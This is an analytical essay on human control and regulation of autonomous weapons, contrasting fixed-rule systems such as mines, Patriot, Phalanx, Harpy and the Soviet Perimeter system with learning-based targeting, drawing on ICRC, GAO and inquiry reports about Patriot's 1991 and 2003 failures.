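# Human control and regulation of rule-based automated weapons compared with learning systems

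## What separates fixed-rule, learning-based and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The simplest example is the anti-personnel mine. After a soldier buries it, it detonates when anything heavier than a set weight presses on it, whether that is an enemy soldier, a civilian or an animal. A more recent example is a drone with a camera and a model trained on pictures of vehicles. An operator sends the drone to an area, where it attacks objects that the model labels as enemy vehicles.

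No one approves individual attacks by either the mine or the drone. The mine is a fixed-rule system, meaning that its response to sensor inputs follows conditions that people wrote. The drone is a learning-based system, because a training procedure used pictures to derive what an enemy vehicle looks like to its camera, without a description written by a person.

How much a weapon does without a person is separate from how its makers specified its behaviour, though people often confuse the two. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of research by the United Nations' disarmament institute, defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree and warns against mistaking it for intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action.

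Official definitions mostly address autonomy alone. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) sets out three: the US Defense Department's, the International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC), and one from a June 2026 text by the chair of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. All three depend on whether a weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention, not on how its software was produced. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accordingly counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

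### From sensor to effect

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes any autonomous robot as a closed loop that senses, processes what it has sensed, and acts. For a weapon, it helps to split the processing into smaller steps.

A sensor measures something, such as weight, heat, light or a radar reflection. Tracking software joins successive measurements into the path of one object, with a speed and a heading. Classification puts the object into a category. The weapon then checks the category, and perhaps the object's position or speed, against a stored firing condition. If they match, the weapon explodes, fires a burst of gunfire or launches an interceptor missile. A weapon's target profile is the set of sensed characteristics that cause it to treat something as a target.

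A mine shortens this chain to almost nothing. It does no tracking, and its weight threshold both classifies the target and triggers the mine. An air-defence gun uses the whole chain, and its software fires if an incoming object is within a certain speed range and on a specific trajectory. The drone's chain has the same steps, but training produced the classification step.

Sari points out that autonomous weapons do not generally define their own sets of targets. An operator picks a category, such as enemy vehicles matching certain parameters, and the system searches for members of it. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and denies that machines can "decide" or "choose" at all. On that view, a weapon "selects" a target only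 in the sense that a sieve selects pebbles, and the decision belongs to whoever switched the weapon on.

### How much a person still does

The usual vocabulary for human involvement refers to a loop:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack.
- **On the loop:** the system attacks unless a person stops it.
- **Out of the loop:** nobody supervises the weapon once it is active, or nobody could stop it in time.

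Some countries have installed border sentry guns that select human targets by themselves but need a person's authorisation to fire, which puts a human in the loop. Most air-defence systems have a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene. Mines have no human in or on the loop.

These labels describe a mode of use more than a type of weapon. The ICRC noted in 2019 that manufacturers had offered sentry guns with an autonomous attack mode, and that a software upgrade could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Such an upgrade would remove the person from the decision to attack without changing the recognition software.

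A human on the loop may have less control than the term suggests. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working control or communication link. Even then, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can leave the supervisor with little influence. Many governments and campaigners therefore call for meaningful human control, which is roughly enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene for an attack to count as a human decision. They do not agree on the exact standard.

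Decision-support systems fall just outside the category of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses deep learning to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images, and passes the results to analysts. It applies no force itself, and a person makes at least one decision between its output and any strike. Sari cautions that such tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the system suggests. A person who confirms hundreds of suggestions is formally in the loop but may contribute little judgement to any one of them.

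### Written rules, frozen models and online learning

The other scale concerns where the weapon's behaviour comes from. The ICRC explains that in rule-based programming, the designer fixes in advance which outputs follow from which inputs. Someone with the source code can read these rules. In machine learning, developers supply data and a training method, which produce a model that the developers did not write directly and often cannot interpret.

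A frozen model, which stops learning before it is fielded, will normally give the same output for the same input. This makes it as repeatable as a written rule, though far harder to interpret. Under online learning, training continues while the system is in use, so its behaviour can drift away from what its testers examined. Most civilian developers stop training before release because combining training and use produces more errors. As a warning, the ICRC cites a chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon expressed extremist views.

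The table places several systems on both scales. It draws on the ICRC's account of existing weapons and on Sari's examples.

| System | What a person still does once it is active | Origin of its response to sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Nothing | Written rule: a weight threshold |
| Phalanx, a shipboard gun against missiles | Supervises and can stop it | Written rules |
| Harpy, a munition that loiters and attacks radars | Nothing, in autonomous mode | Written rule: a stored radio signature |
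| Automatic nuclear retaliation system | Takes no fresh decision at the level of national leadership | Written conditions |
| Border sentry gun | Verifies the target and authorises fire | Either, depending on the recognition software |
| Drone with a trained vehicle recogniser | Depends on the mode | Hybrid: trained classifier, written firing rule |
| Project Maven | Takes every decision to use force | Trained model |

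The most autonomous entries are mostly the least sophisticated. The ICRC likewise found in 2019 that existing weapons that select and attack targets by themselves generally used simple, rule-based software. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. The count is old, and the ICRC's 2026 paper reports that militaries are rapidly integrating AI into targeting, but the survey does show that weapons were already firing by themselves without trained models.

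Hybrid systems don't fit neatly on the second scale. Suppose a drone may fire only if its classifier gives a score above 0.9 for "military vehicle", the object lies inside a marked area, and less than an hour has passed since launch. People wrote all three conditions, and a lawyer could read them. The area and time conditions limit where and when the drone can strike, but the score comes from a trained model, so the rule is subject to every error behind that score. It is also unclear what a score of 0.9 means. The ICRC raises this problem with self-driving cars whose software reports an object as "94% pedestrian", because the figure is itself an estimate and there is no obvious way to decide how high is high enough.

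The risk a classifier poses also depends on how it is used. If it mislabels a bus on an analyst's screen, the analyst can discard the label. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* warns that putting an opaque recogniser inside a weapon with authority to engage could lead to mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen. Since labelling a whole hybrid weapon "AI" or "not AI" conveys little, one has to know which step relies on training and what happens automatically after it.

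### The older line between "automated" and "autonomous"

Older definitions used one pair of words, "automated" and "autonomous", to cover both scales. The 2017 edition of British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined an automated system as one that follows predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defined an autonomous system as one that can understand higher-level intent and find its own way to carry it out. By these definitions, Phalanx is automated, and hardly any weapon in service is autonomous.

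Civilian roboticists use a similar scale, from automatic through automated to autonomous, but the ICRC found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems and no universal agreement on what the words mean. The boundary also shifts over time. Engineers once described aircraft autopilots as intelligent and now class them as merely automated.

Learned systems can also fall outside both British definitions. Under them, a frozen image classifier is not "automated", because it does not follow rules that anyone wrote, and it is not "autonomous", because it does not understand a commander's intent. A state that promised never to build autonomous weapons in the British sense could field every system in the table without breaking its promise. The ICRC treats "automated" and "autonomous" as interchangeable for legal purposes, which seems the better approach.

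### Two senses of predictability

"Predictable" is also ambiguous. The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing what will result from using it. The narrow sense concerns what output the algorithm will produce from a given input, and the broad sense concerns what the weapon will hit, when and where.

A weapon with a predictable algorithm can still have unpredictable effects. A mine's algorithm is about as predictable as possible, since enough weight detonates it. The mine may also be highly reliable, a separate property that measures how often a system fails to work as intended. Yet whoever laid it cannot say who will step on it, or in what year. Similarly, a radar-hunting munition may attack only one type of radar signal and never malfunction, but its user still does not know which radar it will find or whether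 civilians will be next to it.

An autonomous weapon responds to input that its environment supplies after the user has activated it, so its outcomes are somewhat unpredictable even when its rules are perfectly legible. Training adds unpredictability in the algorithm itself. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes to the input of a modern neural network can produce chaotic changes in its output, and engineers typically have no formal theory that guarantees its behaviour. The ICRC observes that nobody can test an autonomous system against every circumstance it may meet, and that even rule-based software becomes less predictable as it grows more complex. The 2025 paper therefore goes too far when it says that deterministic software, unlike neural networks, can be tested exhaustively.

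Users can narrow the range of outcomes without changing the algorithm by restricting the type of target, the area, the duration and the surroundings. A mediocre classifier operating for ten minutes over empty sea may be less risky than a landmine with a faultless pressure switch left under a footpath for decades. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites close-in defensive guns as proof that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour.

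How much predictability is enough remains unsettled. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) asks what level is appropriate for a given use and how to assure it. Spazian and colleagues, summarising that work, report that predictability can change and cannot be measured universally, because it depends partly on the operator's understanding and on the setting. Conroy doubts that predictability deserves so much attention, arguing that in some of the worst recent cases of AI-enabled harm to civilians, the AI did exactly as asked and people had planned the result. Predictability helps users control a weapon, but they can still use it for unlawful purposes.

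### What the law of armed conflict asks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to any weapon, whatever technology it uses. Three of its principles matter most here.

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, as the ICRC puts it, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
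- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target really is a military objective.

The rules of international humanitarian law, including distinction between civilians and military targets, bind the people who use weapons. Someone who lays a mine must therefore comply with distinction, even though the weight that triggers the mine doesn't show whether the victim is a civilian. A vehicle recogniser uses more information, but a lorry may be a lawful target only because of how an army is using it that day, and the ICRC doubts that generalised target profiles can capture such context. It is even more concerned about attacks on people, whose legal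 protection can change moments before a strike.

Lawyers also disagree about when the checking must happen. According to the ICRC, the user has to assess every possible strike before activating the weapon, since nobody intervenes afterwards. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the particular person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found a target. On the ICRC's reading, compliance depends entirely on predicting outcomes at activation. If Sari is right, some of the checking must happen after activation, and either a person must still be there to do it or the machine must do it for them.

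### When a rule counts as regulation

To regulate a weapon meaningfully, a rule should name a feature that people can identify, allow others to check whether a state complies, and change what states build or do. A state can announce that it supports responsible use of military technology without changing anything.

The first test is hard to meet because autonomous weapons, as Conroy notes, are not a single physical or chemical thing. A rule that requires "predictability" but lets each military judge how much is enough does not name a usable feature. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes singling out weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions and defining them by their behaviour. This is more concrete, but behaviour shows up mainly in testing, and outsiders could check it only if a military shared the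 results.

Weapon types are easier to tell apart when the distinguishing feature is physical. An inspector can recognise a pressure-activated mine, but might not be able to tell which of two identical-looking drones needs human approval before it fires, or whether a drone's firing condition was programmed or learned in training.

The last test requires a guess about what states would otherwise have done. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use today's autonomous weapons, mines aside, against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. A treaty that required only these limits would change little at first. But the ICRC also sees these practices loosening, and a treaty that preserved them would then have a real effect. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them to wide use, so the ban's effect was to keep such weapons off the battlefield.

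## How fixed-rule defences and munitions decide to fire

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends troops, ports and cities against aircraft and missiles. Its software applies conditions that engineers wrote, and in one of its modes it can fire without an operator's approval. It is unusually well documented because official investigators published accounts of three lethal failures. In 1991 a battery failed to engage an incoming missile, and the missile killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

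### A Patriot engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), only the control station is staffed during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator work at two consoles there, and a battalion command centre coordinates up to six batteries. The manual describes most of the engagement sequence, and *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains the tracking.

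1. **Detection.** The radar scans a set volume of sky. When a pulse bounces off an object, the computer records a plot, which is a single position.
2. **Tracking.** The computer joins several plots into a track, calculates where the object should appear next, and processes only the radar returns from that window, called the range gate.
3. **Classification.** The software compares the track with stored criteria for different kinds of aircraft and missile.
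4. **Identification.** The system sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a working transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. The track then receives a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile.
5. **Threat ranking.** The computer puts the targets in order of priority for engagement.
6. **Firing.** In semi-automatic mode, an operator selects the target and engages it. In automatic mode, the computer does both unless an operator overrides it.

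After launch, the radar tracks the interceptor and the control station's computer steers it towards the target. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) notes that operators can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

A human is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, but the crew depends on the software for steps 1 to 5 in both. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on the control station's screen. Nobody in the shelter can see the aircraft, so an operator who approves an attack in semi-automatic mode is often relying on the software's label.

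### What people set beforehand

People make much of the decision before any object appears. The battalion's operations officer prepares the tactical data that crews load when they start up the computers. Operators choose the engagement mode according to their unit's standing procedures, and they can choose between automatic and manual identification. They point the radar, load the IFF codes, and set which kinds of object the software will intercept. GAO reports that in the 1991 Gulf War these were ballistic missiles.

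Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly all-or-none", because once an engagement starts, the operator has few chances to influence the computer's logic, short of stopping it. He reports that when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. This changed with the 1991 war, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception.

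### Phalanx and Aegis

The Phalanx shipboard gun has even less time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres to a ship in five seconds, which is too short for an officer to study a track and approve a burst. The useful human decision is whether to put the gun in automatic mode, given what else is flying nearby. The gun's rule for firing also excludes most harmless objects, since few of them head straight for a warship at the speed of a missile.

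Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, is closer to Patriot in range and complexity. Its crews can enter if-then instructions that link a track's speed, height, heading and identity to an action, from an alert to a missile launch. A ship's captain therefore writes part of the rule and can change it between patrols.

In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. An account published by the U.S. Naval Institute reports that specialists on a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, correctly read the airliner's civil transponder code at almost the same moment as *Vincennes* fired. The frigate's former captain said that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The crew of *Vincennes* decided to fire, so the case is not evidence against automatic firing itself. It shows how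 much depends on correct identification, because a false identification can lead either a person or an automatic rule to fire on the wrong target.

### Dhahran, 1991: a clock error

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not engage the Scud. GAO traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

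The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form. Its binary digits (0.000110011001100…) continue without end, like the decimal digits of one third, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits.

The size of the error follows from where the digits stop. GAO does not set out the layout of the register, but 23 binary places, with one bit left over for the sign, reproduce its figures. In units of 2⁻²³ (one part in 8,388,608), the number 0.1 equals 838,860.8. The register kept 838,860 and dropped the remaining 0.8 of a unit:

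0.8 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds lost per tenth of a second

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so its clock had counted

100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

and the accumulated error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A third of a second matters a great deal when the target is a Scud. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which gives a shift in the range gate of 0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres. (Elsewhere GAO puts the Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second. At that speed the shift would be nearer 575 metres.)

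| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% shift, which Israeli users measured |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | About 50% shift, at which the system loses the Scud |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | About five times the shift at which tracking fails |

The radar could detect the Scud during its initial search. The computer then processed returns only from a window hundreds of metres away from the missile. It found nothing there, so the later steps of the engagement had no confirmed track to use.

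The algorithm was predictable in the narrow sense that every Patriot with this software would have made the same error after the same running time, and anyone who knew about the truncation could have calculated it years in advance. But the Army's use of Patriot had changed. The Army had designed it to move around Europe, stay a few hours in one place, and shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, crews left it running for days in fixed positions and used it against missiles flying at more than twice that speed.

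The Army also had a warning from Israeli users, who had recorded their systems' performance and reported the 20% shift on 11 February. US commanders had decided against external data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army's project office corrected the software by 16 February, but assumed American crews were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

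### The Tornado, March 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and shot it down, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met them by descending towards its airfield without answering the IFF challenge. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

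The missing reply had two causes. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew did not know it was not working. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

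The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and it had not answered the IFF challenge. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they spoke to battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system, which encourages automation bias. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

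In the American inquiry, US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both inquiries may be right about the facts, but the British account explains more, because air defences have to expect silent transponders, and the broad criteria led to the aircraft being classified as a missile.

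### The F/A-18, April 2003

Ten days later, near Karbala in Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary of the inquiry, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile heading for itself and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch. The summary doesn't explain why anyone mistook the jet for a missile.

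Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of the shootdowns, describes how the F/A-18 was hit. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference with the radar created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position, found no missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

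The two accounts don't quite agree. In Central Command's summary, operators misread an aircraft and the command centre ordered missiles to be fired. In Hawley's, the track did not correspond to any real object and nobody intended to fire at that moment. A reposted copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes wording from the inquiry that partly matches both. According to the inquiry, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were launched, and the soldiers had not followed the procedure for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's version reasonably well. His is also the only account that explains the false track, although he wrote it more than a decade later and had long criticised the use of automatic mode.

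If Hawley is right about the interference, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because batteries with the same software and the same kind of radar can easily make the same error when exposed to the same interference. Agreement between two observers should raise confidence if their errors are independent, since they will then rarely make the same one.

### Harpy: a simple rule over a wide area

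Harpy, the Israeli munition that loiters and attacks radars, is an anti-radiation weapon, the kind of threat the Patriot crew in Kuwait thought it was facing. It attacks when it detects a signal that matches a stored radar signal. This rule is much simpler than Patriot's because it doesn't involve ranking threats or exchanging identification codes.

The uncertainty comes from how large an area and how long a period the rule covers. Suppose that a munition of this type cruises at 200 kilometres per hour for two hours and can detect a matching radar up to 20 kilometres to either side. These are round numbers for illustration, not Harpy's specifications. The munition could search a strip 400 kilometres long and 40 kilometres wide, or 16,000 square kilometres, while a ship's gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres covers about seven square kilometres.

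To forecast the result, the person who launches the munition would have to know where every matching radar in that strip is, when each will transmit during the next two hours, and what stands beside it. Some of this depends on the enemy, who can move a radar or switch it off. An enemy who knows the stored signal can also set up a decoy transmitter, which will work better the more precisely they know the rule. A predictable algorithm can therefore make the outcome harder for its user to forecast.

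Limiting the same munition to ten minutes in a small area around a radar that scouts have just located would remove most of this uncertainty.

### Do fixed rules make a weapon predictable?

Fixed rules did not allow anyone to foresee what Patriot would hit, even though it broadly has the features usually said to make such weapons predictable: people wrote the conditions for firing, other people can read them, and the same input always produces the same output.

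A rough formula shows what is missing. The number of wrongful attacks to expect from an automatic defence is about

*N* × *p*

where *N* is the number of times a harmless object comes under the weapon's sensors, and *p* is the chance that such an encounter ends in an attack. Reading the code helps with *p*, but doesn't settle it, because *p* also depends on how harmless objects behave in that place: how steeply friendly pilots descend, say, or how often their transponders fail. *N* is entirely a matter of the environment.

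The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units in the 2003 war, and put the number of possible encounters between them in the millions. If every unit had observed every flight once, *N* would have been about 2.5 million. Two wrongful shootdowns would then mean a *p* of less than one in a million, which would be an excellent result in a test.

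Patriot's record looks much worse when judged by what it fired at. The board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of the 11 engagements. The rule was very accurate per encounter, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so its few errors were a large share of the engagements. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

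Hawley makes a similar point from Patriot's history. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. *N* is close to zero there, since hardly anything harmless flies at that height in a nuclear war, and commanders would tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot operates in airspace full of ambiguous objects. Hawley's account of where the logic came from rests on one conversation, but his comparison of the two environments doesn't depend on it.

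Even a correct decision to fire can cause damage on the ground, because the interceptor and its debris have to come down somewhere and the classification rule does not take account of houses under the flight path. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, examine an explosion that damaged homes in Bahrain on 9 March 2026. They assess with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood at the time, and cite the absence of debris from an Iranian drone.

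Fixed rules help make a weapon predictable when people can also say what its sensors will encounter. A short-range gun in automatic mode on open sea is predictable in both senses, because its rule is narrow and few harmless objects can satisfy it. Harpy doesn't meet this condition when it flies over an unfamiliar province, and Patriot didn't meet it in crowded airspace.

### Tracing and correcting the fault

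One advantage of fixed rules is that when such a weapon fails, investigators can find the line of code or the setting responsible, and engineers can change it. Few investigators of a trained model could identify a fault so exactly. GAO's staff examined the programs and machine instructions behind the Dhahran error, then checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. The Army had taken five days to produce that correction after receiving the Israeli data. The British board could likewise identify a specific set of criteria and say in which direction they should change.

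Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added oversight of decisions to engage and taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, listed better combat identification and fewer false tracks among the aims of Patriot's 2018 software and hardware. Presumably these changes prevented some errors, though nobody can know how many.

But someone still has to notice a traceable fault and repair it in time. The Dhahran correction arrived a day late. IFF's weakness was also an old problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged low rates of positive identification in past exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

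Tighter criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile would probably have saved the Tornado, but they would also make the system more likely to miss a real missile with an unusual flight path. Because a descending jet and an incoming missile can look alike to the radar, no setting removes both errors, and engineers can only choose which one happens more often.

The reply fails more seriously when rules interact. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, no single instruction was faulty. Automatic mode made sense against ballistic missiles, and commanders had sensibly decided to keep launchers on standby because of the Tornado. But with both in place, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. An engineer checking the software line by line would have found nothing to correct, because part of the problem lay in a procedure and in what one officer remembered about his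 batteries' mode.

Unforeseen inputs cause similar trouble. A written rule produces an output for any input, including a track created by interference or a clock reading its designers never expected. Engineers can add a condition for each case they learn of, but the next case may differ from those already covered. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

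After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force's immediate remedy was to restrict the Patriot batteries' authority to fire rather than change their code. The batteries could no longer fire, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force's own controllers approved the specific engagement. This ended the shootdowns, but it also largely removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Iraq launched no more missiles for the batteries to intercept.

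## How an automatic nuclear retaliation system works

An automatic retaliation system can order a nuclear strike when certain conditions are met, without a new decision by the national leadership. The best-documented example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union put on combat duty in 1985. Like Patriot, it follows rules that people wrote, but outsiders have no manual or accident report to consult.

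Most public knowledge of the Soviet system comes from three men. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications specialist, helped build it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it. He made the system public in a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist, wrote a history of it, *The Dead Hand*.

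The accounts of Blair, Hoffman and Yarynich are not independent. Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Yarynich gave Blair key details, and Hoffman also relied on Yarynich. American officials corroborated parts of Blair's account, but where all three men agree, they may be repeating what Yarynich knew.

### From activation to launch

The clearest accounts of the sequence are Hoffman's interview with Daily Kos (2009) and Yarynich's interview with the journalist Thompson (2009) in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Blair supplies most of the detail about the radio links and rockets.

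1. **Activation.** The system lies semi-dormant until someone senior switches it on in a crisis. Hoffman says this is the Soviet leader. In Blair's account, the General Staff, the top military command, does it by sending a radio station a message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles.
2. **Check for detonations.** Sensors look for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
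3. **Check for lost contact.** If there have been explosions, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff. If the links still work and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, since living commanders can give their own orders.
4. **Passing of authority.** If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
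5. **Command rockets.** A buried low-frequency antenna sends the launch order to sites up to 600 miles away, where special rockets take off. They carry radio transmitters and broadcast the order during a flight of about 30 minutes over the missile fields.
6. **Launch.** The nuclear missiles that receive the signal fire themselves. Blair says this includes mobile missiles on trucks, and that local crews need do nothing.

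The rule in steps 1 to 4 is short enough to write in one line:

authority passes to the bunker if *A* and *D* and *L*

where *A* means that someone has activated the system, *D* that the sensors have registered nuclear detonations, and *L* that contact with the General Staff is lost. All three must hold. An earthquake might confuse a seismic sensor, but it would not launch anything while the system was switched off or the General Staff was still answering.

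None of the three conditions identifies the attacker. *D* indicates that nuclear weapons have gone off, and *L* that commanders are silent, but neither shows which country is responsible or whether it acted on purpose. Whoever activates the system presumably already has a particular enemy in mind.

The Soviet military tested the chain on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual at first. The test showed that the relay worked, but it could not show how the sensors and timers would behave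 during a real nuclear attack.

Step 6 also removed an informal safeguard. In earlier Soviet exercises, many officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it, according to Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws heavily on Hoffman's book. Perimeter's rockets bypassed such officers and could launch the modern types of intercontinental missile directly. In 1985, the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, carrying more than 6,400 warheads.

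### Must someone in the bunker act?

The accounts conflict most over step 4. In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team had to be present only for "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest of the apparatus was totally automated. In his account, the equipment composes the launch order. Hoffman describes three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground, with a checklist of the three conditions. If all three hold, the officers may launch, but the equipment does not launch automatically. He says Soviet planners drew up a version without the officers and dropped it as too risky.

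Yarynich told Thompson much the same. He said that Soviet engineers had designed several systems before 1985 that needed no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all. With Perimeter, he said, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline *can*—launch".

Former Soviet officials also contradicted each other when BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed them in the early 1990s. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically once someone had activated it. Vitaly Katayev, a senior defence adviser to the Communist Party, agreed that the system was operational but said it was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that a marshal had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

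The evidence favours the view that a person must act before the system launches. Yarynich worked on the system himself, and his account explains why some officials remembered a fully automatic design. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also holds that a launch needs human input, and Blair later called the retaliation "semi-automatic". Blair's 1993 article may describe the same bunker that Hoffman does. The same officers at the same controls could be carrying out mechanical procedures or deciding whether to launch, depending on whether their orders allowed them to refuse. Those orders have never become public.

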